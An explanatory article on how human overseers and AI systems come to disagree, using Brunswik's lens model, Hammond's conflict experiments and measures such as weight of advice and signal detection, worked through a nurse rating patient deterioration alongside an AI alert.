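# Resolving disagreements between human overseers and AI by showing how each reached its judgement

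## The overseer's problem and the kinds of feedback

In human oversight of AI, a person, the overseer, must accept, reject or correct an AI system's judgements. Oversight is useful only if the overseer sometimes correctly disagrees with the system. When the two disagree, the overseer needs a way to work out which of them is wrong. Designers can provide the outcomes of earlier cases, or an account of how the system reached its answer. Psychologists began comparing these kinds of feedback in the 1960s, in experiments on how people make judgements under uncertainty and why two people with the same facts judge differently.

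Hospitals already use AI systems to watch for patients who are about to get worse. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically calls a hospital's rapid response team. The automatic calls were associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more frequent use of the team. In other designs, the software only supplies a rating, and a nurse decides how to respond.

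### A nurse and an AI system disagree

Suppose, in a simplified example, that a nurse and an AI system each rate, from 0 to 10, the risk that a patient will deteriorate within a day. Both use the same three cues, which are pieces of information that a judge can use to assess a case: breathing rate, blood pressure and heart rate. This patient is breathing fast, with normal blood pressure and a slightly raised heart rate. The nurse rates the risk at 7 and the AI system rates it at 3. Over many patients, the nurse's ratings have followed breathing rate most closely, while the AI system's have followed blood pressure. The nurse must now decide whether to watch this patient closely or move on to the next bed, and nobody yet knows which rating is right.

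The ward's software could give the nurse any of the following:

- **The outcomes of past cases.** A patient last week had the same pair of ratings, 7 and 3, and went to intensive care the next morning.
- **The AI system's weights**, meaning how strongly its ratings depend on each cue. Blood pressure counts for most, breathing rate for little.
- **The weights that really predict deterioration**, which a statistician can work out from the records of patients whose fate is known.
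- **The nurse's own weights**, which the nurse may never have put into numbers.
- **The AI system's written reasons**, perhaps a sentence to the effect that stable blood pressure makes deterioration unlikely.

Any of these except the outcomes could be called an "explanation", though some are about the AI system, one is about patients and one is about the nurse. Research on AI advice has often not distinguished between them. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, observe that most of this research assumes a single format, in which the user accepts or ignores a recommendation that may come with an explanation. They propose treating an interface as separate pieces of information, each of which influences the user's reasoning in its own way.

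In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University describe a real experiment that closely resembles the invented case. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rate their concern about ten past intensive-care patients. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with annotations that picked out the relevant data in the patient's chart, or with both prediction and annotations. The researchers scored how well the ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100 per cent means that the ratings no longer separated the two groups at all. Nurses without AI easily handled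 some of the cases on which the algorithm did badly.

Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo thought the bar overwhelmed any effect of the annotations, even where the annotated data did not support the prediction. The annotations only pointed at data in the chart. Participants saw neither the algorithm's weights nor the weights that actually predict an emergency, so the experiment did not test whether showing those weights would have helped more.

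### The lens model

The lens model, from the psychology of perception, separates these kinds of information. Egon Brunswik developed it from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, and later psychologists extended it from seeing objects to judging patients, shares and the weather, as Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) recount in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. The model has three parts, with the cues in the middle. On one side is a fact the judge wants to know but cannot observe, here whether the patient will deteriorate, and on the other is the judge's answer. The judge reaches the fact only through the cues, much as light reaches the eye through a lens.

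Lines from the hidden fact to the cues show how strongly each cue really goes with that fact, which Brunswik's followers call the cue's ecological validity. Lines from the cues to the answer show how strongly the judge's answers depend on each cue. These strengths are the judge's cue weights. A judge whose cue weights resemble the ecological validities will tend to be accurate. Almost no judge can be perfectly accurate, because the cues are imperfect and some patients who breathe fast, for example, are only anxious.

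Researchers can estimate a judge's weights without asking the judge about them. They apply regression, a statistical method, to the judge's answers on many cases to find which combination of cues best reproduces those answers. Kenneth Hammond did this with clinical psychologists in a 1955 study that Kaufmann and colleagues use as their example. Ten clinicians each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation between estimate and score was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The method also yields weights on both sides of the lens, so it can help show where a judge goes wrong as well as how often.

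Cues also tend to be correlated. A patient in trouble may have both a fast pulse and fast breathing, so two judges who rely on different cues can agree about most patients. Their difference becomes visible only when a patient's cues conflict, as in the nurse's case.

In 1965 Hammond added a second judge to the picture. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) describes the resulting theory, in which two people can be in conflict even when their motives and values don't clash, because they use the same cues differently. They may also disagree because they apply their own weights inconsistently from case to case, and an equation separates this kind of disagreement from a real difference in weights. An AI system can take the second judge's place without changing the theory. The comparison doesn't require a known right answer. One can see where the nurse's weights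 differ from the AI system's before the patient's outcome is known, but that comparison alone doesn't show which of them is right.

The picture assumes that both judges see the same cues, but on a real ward they often will not. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, had nurses record how worried they were about each patient, because models built on electronic records may miss information available to a nurse at the bedside. A nurse who rates a patient 7 because the patient looks grey and confused is using a fourth cue, so displaying the weights on the other three will not settle the disagreement. *Attribution and Persuasion*, a theoretical paper from 2024, distinguishes between attending to different things and comprehending the same things differently. In its model, when the disagreement comes from attention, better AI attention makes a person's own comprehension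 more valuable. When it comes from comprehension, the AI system's skill substitutes for the person's.

### Outcome feedback and cognitive feedback

Outcome feedback means being told, after a case, what the right answer was. When experience provides any feedback, it is usually this kind. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarises an early experiment in which Peterson, Hammond and Summers had 29 nurses predict a value from three cues 200 times. The nurses saw the true value after every prediction, but nobody told them the cues' weights, so they had to infer them from the answers. The real weights were two thirds, one third and zero for the first 100 trials, and then the experimenters reversed them. The nurses' own weights fell into the right order within the first 20 trials, but after the reversal they did not do so until the third block of 20.

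A ward gives such answers much more sparingly. Romero-Brufau and colleagues counted 169 outcome events in 31,159 patient-shifts, or roughly one for every 184.

Cognitive feedback gives learners information about cue weights and about how consistently a judge applies them, so they don't have to infer these themselves. It usually comes after a block of cases, because no one can estimate weights from a single case. In a 1989 review, whose abstract Holzworth reprints, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided cognitive feedback into three parts. Dhami and Olsson list what each part includes.

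*Task information* describes the side of the lens where the hidden fact is. It includes how strongly each cue correlates with the outcome, how the cues correlate with one another, and how predictable the outcome is. The nurse might be told that breathing rate is the best of the three predictors and that even the best use of all three leaves many cases in doubt.

*Information about the judge*, which the 1989 review calls cognitive information, describes how much weight the nurse actually gives each cue and how consistently. This can surprise people. A nurse who believes all three cues count equally may learn that heart rate has hardly affected any rating in months.

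*Information about the match* between the two sides, or functional validity information, measures how closely the judge's answers have followed the truth and breaks that measure into components. A nurse might learn that their last hundred ratings correlated at 0.5 with the patients' outcomes.

The three can be given separately or together, and experimenters have varied them to see which one accounts for the effect of feedback, as Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) did in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. Written reasons don't obviously fit this scheme. A sentence about stable blood pressure may contain both a claim about the task (stable pressure makes deterioration unlikely) and a claim about the AI system (this is why the rating is low), and either can be true without the other.

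### An AI system's weights describe another judge

The 1989 scheme has one judge. A ward with an AI system has two, and a nurse who is shown the AI system's weights is getting information about the other judge. The weights are easily mistaken for task information because they are numbers attached to cues, as in a table of real predictors, and the AI system may have learned them from thousands of patients. But they show the nurse how deterioration works only as far as the AI system has got deterioration right. If blood pressure really is the best predictor, showing the nurse the AI system's weights teaches the task. If the AI system has overrated blood pressure, its weights look just as authoritative, and a nurse who adopts them will make the same mistake on the very patients for whom a second opinion was supposed to help.

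*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) shows that the weights of AI systems can differ greatly from those of a human court. It reports lens-model weights for ten language models, estimated on 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial, and compares them with weights estimated from the court's own decisions. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical patterns of weights, 0 means unrelated patterns and negative values mean opposed ones, the models ranged from −0.211 to 0.844. In a second study, five models judged consumer credit applications, half of them good risks and half bad. DeepSeek-v3.2 classed 5.5 per cent of the applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini classed 68 per cent, yet both were right about half the time, about as often as by guessing. An overseer who studied either model's weights could learn a good deal about how it judges applicants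 but would learn almost nothing about who is a good credit risk.

The same caution applies to weights estimated from human decisions. They describe how a particular judge decided, even when that judge is an institution whose staff are used to following its decisions. In the credit study, the bank's past decisions put about as much weight on sex, marital status and being a foreign worker as on housing or length of employment. Weller and Barkett conclude that bringing a model closer to such a policy is not always desirable.

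A disagreement between the nurse and the AI system can shrink because both come closer to the truth, or just because they come closer to each other. Dhami and Olsson report that pairs of people in the early conflict experiments might compromise when they received no outcome feedback, which reduced the conflict without any inaccuracy they could observe. A nurse who sees the AI system's weights and moves from 7 to 5 has halved the disagreement, but the patient's condition has not changed.

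### Catching errors or deferring

Any form of feedback should therefore be judged by whether it helps people find the AI system's errors or makes them defer to it. People can fail by accepting wrong advice from the system, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting right advice, which is called underreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review research that tries to measure both. They point out that how often a person agrees with an AI system reveals neither, because it does not show when the person or the system was correct. Researchers call the rejection of wrong advice a corrective override. It depends on discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which differs from a general readiness to agree.

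*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows the difference in an experiment with an AI system that was right on 75 per cent of trials. Participants rejected its advice on 30.5 per cent of all trials, and on 20.8 per cent the advice they rejected was correct. They therefore caught a little under two fifths of the system's errors and rejected more than a quarter of its right answers. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw explanations, a breakdown of the advice by type of input, or both. With both additions, the share of trials on which people correctly accepted or correctly rejected the advice rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. This share rose because participants agreed more often with a system that was usually right, and they became no better at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75 per cent and caught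 no errors.

Underreliance is less alarming than overreliance, but just as real. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to gain from a correct AI answer, and the AI misled them on 1.7 per cent of the occasions when they started out right.

Which failure does more harm depends on the setting. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is worse for community health workers, because one who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This seems right for the nurse as long as the AI system's rating is the lower of the two. If the nurse wrongly accepts the system's 3, she walks away from a patient who is getting worse, whereas wrongly rejecting it leads to a few unnecessary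 checks. But if the nurse's rating is 3 and the system's is 7, wrongly rejecting the system's rating becomes the worse error, because she then leaves the patient unwatched, which the hospital bought the system to prevent.

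## Two sources of disagreement: different weights and inconsistent use of them

The nurse's 7 and the AI system's 3 may come from different weights, or the nurse may have applied her usual weights inconsistently after a long night. The cause matters for the choice of feedback, because showing the nurse the AI system's weights cannot correct that inconsistency. The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, separates the two causes.

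### The lens model equation for two judges

Dhami and Olsson give the equation in this form:

agreement = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

Agreement is the correlation between the two judges' answers over a set of cases. The other symbols come from the regression that finds each judge's weights. A judge's modelled answer to a case is the answer the judge would have given by applying those weights perfectly.

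- *G* is policy similarity, the correlation between the two judges' modelled answers. It is 1 when both judges use the same weights, or weights in the same proportions.
- *R₁* and *R₂* are the two judges' consistency. Each is the correlation between one judge's actual answers and that judge's modelled answers.
- *C* is the correlation between the leftovers, the parts of the two judges' answers that the models fail to reproduce. It rises above 0 when, for example, both judges react to something that isn't among the cues.
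- The square roots measure how large each judge's leftovers are. A judge with a consistency of 1 has none, and then the whole second half of the equation disappears.

Researchers often assume that C is zero, so that agreement is just G·R₁·R₂. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) drops the term containing C because it is usually small, and stresses that, because the remaining factors are multiplied, inconsistency in either judge lowers agreement, however similar their weights. The paper describes a study of the hiring policies of 16 insurance agency managers, whose consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Even if the least and most consistent managers had used identical weights, their ratings would have correlated at only about 0.3.

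Hammond and Grassia used the term false disagreement for cases where judges share the same weights but reach different answers because at least one of them applies the weights inconsistently. They also described false agreement, in which the weights differ but inconsistency happens to bring the answers together. For example, a nurse whose usual weights would give a 7 puts down a 3 at the end of a shift, and the AI system's rating is also 3. False agreement is probably more dangerous in oversight, because nobody investigates a case when the ratings match.

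The same equation also measures a judge's accuracy when the true outcome replaces the second judge. G then measures how closely the judge's weights match the real ones, and R₂ measures how well the best possible use of the cues would predict the outcome.

### The nurse's case in numbers

Suppose the three cues have been rescaled so that each has the same spread and a higher value is always more worrying. Suppose also that they are uncorrelated and that C is zero. All the weights below are invented.

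| | Breathing rate | Heart rate | Blood pressure | Consistency or predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| AI system | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| True relation to deterioration | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

With cues like these, calculating G starts with multiplying the two judges' weights for each cue and adding the results: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.27. The square root of the sum of squared weights is 0.68 for the nurse and 0.70 for the AI system. Dividing 0.27 by the product of these two numbers gives a G of 0.57. Agreement is then 0.57 × 0.80 × 0.98, or 0.45.

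The same calculation against the true weights gives a G of 0.98 for the nurse and just under 0.72 for the AI system. Multiplying each G by consistency and predictability gives an accuracy of 0.71 for the nurse and 0.63 for the AI system. The AI system is almost perfectly consistent, but its weights are poor enough that the nurse, who applies nearly correct weights unevenly, is still more accurate.

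Feedback could change the nurse's judgements in several ways:

| What the nurse does | Agreement with the AI system | Nurse's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Copies the AI system's weights | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Learns the true weights | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Keeps her own weights and reaches a consistency of 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

Copying the AI system's weights reduces disagreement the most, but it also lowers the nurse's accuracy the most. She even becomes less accurate than the system, because she applies its poor weights inconsistently. A hospital that judged the software by how well nurses came to agree with it would choose the worst of these four outcomes. Learning the true weights hardly helps this nurse, because hers were already almost right and she needs to apply them more consistently.

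Her consistency of 0.80 matches the average in *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which pooled lens model studies covering 259 task environments. The match between people's weights and the real ones averaged 0.81, predictability 0.79, C 0.05 and accuracy 0.55. Karelaia and Hogarth estimated that average accuracy would have risen to 0.64 if people had applied their own weights with perfect consistency.

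A single disagreement isn't enough to tell whether the cause is different weights or inconsistent use of them. Take a patient whose breathing rate is two standard deviations above average, whose heart rate is half a standard deviation above and whose blood pressure is average. On the rescaled measure, the nurse's weights give this patient 1.35, the AI system's give 0.55 and the true weights give 1.15. But at a consistency of 0.80, the nurse's ratings of identical patients would vary around 1.35 with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The gap between her rating and the AI system's might therefore nearly disappear one day and be 50% larger than their weights alone would produce on another.

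Some of the variation in the nurse's judgements that the weights fail to reproduce may come from a fourth cue, such as how grey the patient looks, rather than from carelessness. If that cue helps predict the outcome in a way the other three don't, C is above zero in the equation for her accuracy. With the numbers above, giving up such impressions to reach a consistency of 0.98 would lower a nurse's accuracy only if C exceeded about 0.6, which is far above the average of 0.05. However, Karelaia and Hogarth found a higher average, 0.13, in tasks where people had to identify or assess the cues for themselves, as a nurse at a bedside does.

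*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, counts consistent differences between judges as one kind of noise, alongside each judge's own inconsistency. Doherty and colleagues object that consistent differences often reflect honest differences of opinion and deserve examination. Their objection is especially strong in oversight, because a nurse whose weights matched the AI system's exactly could catch only its random errors, and a system with a consistency of 0.98 makes few of those.

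### Hammond's conflict experiment

Hammond's 1965 design first gives two people different weights, so the experimenter knows where their disagreement comes from. Güngör's *The Role of Differential Connotations in Interpersonal Conflict* describes a political version in which participants predicted the future level of democracy in invented countries. Each country was presented on a card with two scales, one for how far elections determined the government and one for how much the state controlled individuals.

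In the training stage, the two partners worked separately on a series of 60 cards. For one, the level of democracy closely followed state control, with a correlation of about 0.95, and was unrelated to elections, while for the other it followed elections and was unrelated to state control. Training ended when a participant's predictions over 15 cards in a row correlated at least 0.75 with the relevant scale and at most 0.25 with the other. Nobody told the partners they had learned different things.

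They then sat down together with 20 more cards, which supposedly described real nations. The experimenter had changed the task so that both scales now correlated equally with the answer, at 0.67. Each card went through the same steps:

1. Each partner studied the card and wrote down a prediction alone.
2. The partners told each other their predictions and talked until they settled on a joint one.
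3. Each secretly wrote down what they now thought the right answer was.
4. The experimenter gave them the correct answer.

The secret revision shows whether people changed their minds or only gave way. *Compromise, Learning and Cognitive Change as a Function of Induced Cognitive Conflict* (Wharton, 1966) followed the same steps. It measured yielding as the distance from a person's first private answer to the joint answer, and cognitive change as the distance from the first private answer to the second. Hospital software that records only a nurse's final entry can't tell the two apart. A nurse who enters a 5 after seeing the AI system's 3 may have reconsidered the patient or may only want to avoid an argument.

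Both partners in Hammond's design are half right. If the two scales were unrelated in the second stage, as they were in training, someone who used only one scale could reach an accuracy of at most 0.67, while someone who used both equally could reach about 0.95. Each partner can therefore learn from the other, which makes agreement easier to reach than in the nurse's case, where the AI system's weights are simply worse.

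Even so, Güngör reports that conflict reduction was "remarkably slow" in the earlier experiments, and that in one study across several countries the partners' differences first shrank and then grew again. Güngör suspected that partners who had worked out what "elections" and "state control" measured then discovered that they felt differently about them. Among the 16 pairs whose partners had received the same training, conflict did increase after the tenth card in those whose partners felt differently about the two terms. But Güngör measured those feelings the day after the discussion, so the discussion may have caused the difference. The effect also appeared only after Güngör narrowed the analysis from about ten concepts per pair to these two.

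### Why conflict persists after the weights converge

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer ran a long series of such experiments and reviewed the field in 1976. According to Dhami and Olsson, his central finding was that conflict can continue between people who want to agree and have come to use the cues in similar ways. Over the trials, the partners' weights converge, so G rises, but their consistency falls and agreement barely improves. Consistency falls because people give up their old weights faster than they adopt new ones, so for a while their answers follow neither set closely.

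A fall in the nurse's consistency can hide a change in her weights. If she moves halfway to the AI system's weights, to 0.4 for breathing rate, 0.3 for heart rate and 0.35 for blood pressure, G rises from 0.57 to 0.89. But if her consistency falls from 0.80 to 0.51 at the same time, agreement is 0.44, almost the same as before, and her accuracy drops from 0.71 to 0.44. Someone comparing only the two sets of ratings would conclude that she had ignored the AI system.

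Inconsistency also makes the other judge harder to understand. Doherty and colleagues quote Brehmer's argument that people who can find no systematic difference between themselves and an opponent will explain the conflict by motives or ability, often with "assumptions about hidden sinister motives on the part of the other". Knowing the other person for a long time does little to prevent misunderstanding. In a re-enactment of the negotiations over a 1971 strike at Dow Chemical, managers and union representatives were confident that they knew their counterparts' policies after years of bargaining, but they were wrong. The weights they reported for themselves didn't match their own ratings very closely either. A nurse could easily blame erratic software for day-to-day variation in her disagreements with an AI system when most of it comes from her own inconsistency.

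Consistency can also rise. In a 1977 experiment by McCarthy, which Dhami and Olsson include in their summary of later work, participants brought their own existing differences and never saw a correct answer. Their consistency and similarity both increased over the trials. At the start, agreement between partners depended more on consistency than on similarity. In another 1977 study, by Summers and colleagues, people already had very similar policies on how to solve social problems, and their lower consistency was mainly what limited agreement.

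**Task predictability.** Brehmer found that partners agreed less when the outcome was hard to predict. The reason was lower consistency, since their weights were no further apart. Holzworth's 1983 experiment also found less agreement on a less predictable task and no effect on the similarity of weights. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages seem to conflict with this, because consistency had almost no correlation with predictability (0.08) across their 259 environments. But they compared very different tasks and left out conflict experiments. Experiments that vary predictability within a single task are better evidence of how the same two judges would respond if their task became harder.

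Predictability also affects who learns from whom. When only one partner had learned the best weights, the other learned from that partner if the task was highly predictable. On an unpredictable task, both partners began by relying less on their original weights. The one with the best weights soon went back to them because the correct answers showed that they worked. A nurse with good weights might also start to rely on them less when an AI system disagrees with her, but on most shifts she will see no outcome that shows they work.

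When the cues were correlated, Brehmer's partners agreed more even though they changed their weights less. They could get good answers without giving up much of their old policy. In the nurse's case, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of cues would raise G from 0.57 to 0.87 and agreement from 0.45 to 0.68, with no change in anyone's weights or consistency. Copying the AI system's weights would also reduce the nurse's accuracy less, from 0.72 to 0.66 if predictability stayed the same.

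Brehmer thought that people changed their weights to become more accurate, and that they looked for a compromise mainly when they could not tell how accurate they were or could not achieve accuracy. An older experiment by Todd, Hammond and Wilkins seems to contradict this. Wharton reports that it found more compromise when participants received unambiguous feedback about accuracy. This may be a result of the experiment's design. If both cues count equally and each partner has learned to use only one, the right answer will often lie between their two predictions, and they will learn from accurate feedback to compromise. A nurse and an AI system have no guarantee that the right answer lies between 7 and 3.

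### Criticisms of the research and of its successor

This line of work almost stopped after Brehmer's review. Dhami and Olsson found 126 later publications that cited either Hammond's 1965 article or the review, but only 17 of them used the lens model to study conflict. Former researchers in the field told them that the main questions had seemed settled, that the experiments needed many participants and a lot of time, and that students often lacked the statistical training. Dhami and Olsson think the questions were far from settled. Few researchers had followed up Brehmer's call to study the causes and effects of inconsistency.

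Dhami and Olsson also criticise how the 17 studies changed Hammond's design. Seven had no training stage, so the experimenters could not be sure what the participants disagreed about or why. In seven, the partners never interacted. Some gave a participant the judgements of a simulated person, for instance, which makes it impossible to study how two people learn from each other. The lack of interaction matters less for AI oversight, because many overseers see only a rating on a screen and cannot argue with it.

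In the 1990s, a separate body of research on "task conflict" took over much of the subject. It relies on questionnaires in which members of a work group rate, from 1 to 5, how often they disagree about ideas or opinions. Dhami and Olsson object that respondents may understand words such as "conflict" and "ideas" differently. The scale also can't distinguish people who hold different policies from people who apply the same policy inconsistently. Because these researchers seldom run experiments, they can show how conflict correlates with satisfaction or performance but not whether one causes the other. However, they study real workplaces, which Hammond's followers did only occasionally.

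Dhami and Olsson also criticise the lens model's mathematics. Regression assumes that a judge adds up all the cues with the same weights every time, yet people often use simple rules and may decide on one cue alone. A nurse might call anyone who is breathing very fast high-risk and consult heart rate only for the rest. Even if she followed this rule perfectly, the regression would not fully reproduce her ratings, and she would appear somewhat inconsistent. The same problem arises with an AI system that relies on different inputs for different patients. A single set of weights then describes its average behaviour and may be wrong about the case at hand.

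### When agreement is weak evidence

The lens model equation compares judges who look at the same cues. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI system who must answer a yes-or-no question, each with a collection of cues, some of them shared. Each cue favours one answer by an amount measured in log odds, so separate pieces of evidence can be combined by adding. The central quantity is the overlap coefficient, λ, which is the share of the AI system's cues that the person already has.

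The more cues two judges share, the less their agreement should raise confidence. Suppose that a nurse and an AI system are equally capable and each is separately 80 per cent sure that a patient will deteriorate, which is odds of 4 to 1. If they share no cues, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, and the nurse should be 94 per cent sure. If they share half their cues, the correct weight on each source is 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the proportion shared. This gives a weight of two thirds and a combined probability of about 86 per cent. If they share all their cues, the AI system's answer adds nothing and the probability stays at 80 per cent. A nurse who treats a matching rating as independent confirmation would be 94 per cent sure in all three cases.

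Kong and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and it can make a person less accurate with AI help than without it. If the person gives the AI system's evidence full weight and ignores the overlap, this can happen once they already know more than half of the system's cues. At an overlap of 0.9, any AI system whose evidence carries less than 80 per cent as much information as the person's own will make them less accurate. The loss can be small, as when a person who is right 76 per cent of the time alone falls to about 75 per cent with an AI system 40 per cent as informative. Some distrust of the system reduces the harm, because a person who discounts its evidence also discounts the part they would have counted twice.

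In this model both parties interpret their cues correctly, so two equally capable judges with all the same cues would never disagree. The nurse and the AI system have identical cues but disagree because at least one of them weighs the cues badly. But shared weights, much like shared cues, make agreement weaker evidence that a judgement is right. Once the nurse has copied the AI system's weights, a matching rating from her mostly repeats the system's judgement, including its mistake about blood pressure.

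Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an answer from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent. The estimated overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, though it was about 0.20 in mathematics. Agreement was therefore fairly good evidence in this experiment, but participants gave the AI systems' evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. These data can't test the model's prediction of harm at high overlap. Overlap would probably be much higher between a nurse and an AI system reading the same chart.

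The researchers also simulated a better-calibrated participant. Whenever the person and the AI system disagreed, a rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and how often the system answered that question correctly. With GPT-4o, the rule raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 per cent, mostly by choosing the AI system's answer more often. With Llama, it was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the real participants. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the participants being able to read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only the two numbers.

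## Telling error-catching from deference

Most experiments that compare kinds of feedback measure success by how far people move towards the AI system's answer, how often they agree with it or how often they end up right. Feedback can raise all three measures while people catch fewer of the system's errors than before.

### Weight of advice

Where answers are numbers, like the nurse's ratings, researchers usually ask for one answer before the advice and another after it. They then calculate the weight of advice:

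weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A nurse who starts at 7, sees the AI system's 3 and settles on 5 has moved two of the four points towards the system's score, so she has given its advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that studies typically find a mean weight of about 0.3, so people tend to favour their own judgement. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how the weight reflects a person's opinion of the adviser. If they weight each source by its precision, giving the advice a weight of w means treating it as w/(1 − w) times as precise as their own estimate, which is a little under half as precise when w is 0.3.

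When the advice is close to the first answer, a small revision can push the ratio outside the range 0 to 1. If the nurse starts at 7 and the AI system says 6.5, revising to 6 gives a weight of 2, and revising to 7.5 gives −1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that people overshoot the advice in about 6 per cent of cases in the literature, and follows the common practice of lowering weights above 1 to 1. A mean can also hide a mixture of strategies. People who adopt the advice outright three times in ten and otherwise ignore it have a mean weight of 0.3, even though they never combine the advice with their own answer.

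The bigger problem for oversight is that the formula leaves out the right answer. People do give more weight to an adviser who is better overall. In an experiment in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, those randomly given a poor adviser had an average weight of 0.26, and those given a good one 0.52. But an overseer already knows that the AI system is good on the whole. She needs to move less towards its answer in the particular cases where it is wrong, and an average over all cases can't show whether she does.

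### Agreement, accuracy and the four-way split

For yes-or-no answers, the counterpart is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI system's. Team accuracy is the share of final answers that are right. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy and eight the agreement rate. Team accuracy can vary widely even when the agreement rate and the AI system's accuracy are both known. Suppose the system is right on two thirds of cases and people follow it on two thirds. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that their accuracy can then be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 per cent, depending on which third they reject.

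In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) sort every decision into four groups: accepting right advice, accepting wrong advice, overriding right advice and overriding wrong advice. Team accuracy is the share of decisions in which the person accepts right advice or overrides wrong advice. The AI system's own accuracy is the share in which its advice is right, whether or not the person accepts it. Both include the right advice the person accepts, so the team is more accurate than the system only if the person overrides more wrong answers than right ones.

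In a hypothetical test of 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI system is right on 80. An overseer works through the cases with no display, display A or display B.

| | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 | 72 | 64 |
| Right answers overridden | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong answers overridden | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Agreement rate | 66% | 88% | 70% |
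| Team accuracy | 66% | 76% | 78% |

Displays A and B improve the overseer's accuracy by similar amounts, but she catches only 4 of the 20 errors with A and 14 with B. With A she catches fewer errors than with no display, and her accuracy rises because she accepts 16 more right answers. Counting caught errors and accepted right answers separately changed the conclusion about the displays in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

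All three versions of the overseer are less accurate than the AI system alone, which gets 80 right. Even with display B, she overrides 16 right answers and catches 14 wrong ones. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would take her out of the process. But accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and overriding a right one, and on a ward these mistakes rarely do equal harm. With display B, the overseer does better than the system alone if an accepted error does over about 15 per cent more harm than an unnecessary override. With display A, an accepted error has to do more than twice as much harm.

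The four-way split does not distinguish a nurse who relied on the AI system for a right answer from one who would have given that answer anyway. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected a first answer before showing the advice. Researchers can then concentrate on cases where the first answer and the advice differ, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, reliance cannot be measured when they agree. Two rates summarise the result. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right kept it when the advice was wrong.

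Asking for a first answer makes the test less realistic. Schoeffer and colleagues object that in many real jobs nobody decides independently before the AI system does, and that people may stick too closely to their first guess. The two rates also leave out cases where the person and the system both start out wrong, so they would not measure the benefit of a display that helped a nurse notice a shared mistake. Raees and Papangelis found only two studies that used a scheme covering every combination of first answer, advice and final answer.

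### Discrimination and the tendency to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, reduces the four groups to two numbers. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to oversight. In the simplest version, the overseer forms an impression of how sound each piece of advice is. Right advice makes a better impression on average than wrong advice, but some wrong advice makes a better impression than some right advice. The overseer accepts any advice that makes a better impression than some threshold.

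Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions made by right and wrong advice, in standard deviations. The general tendency to accept, written c, is the position of the threshold. Let H be the share of right advice that the overseer accepts and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A d′ of 0 means she cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means she tends to accept advice, and a positive c means she tends to reject it.

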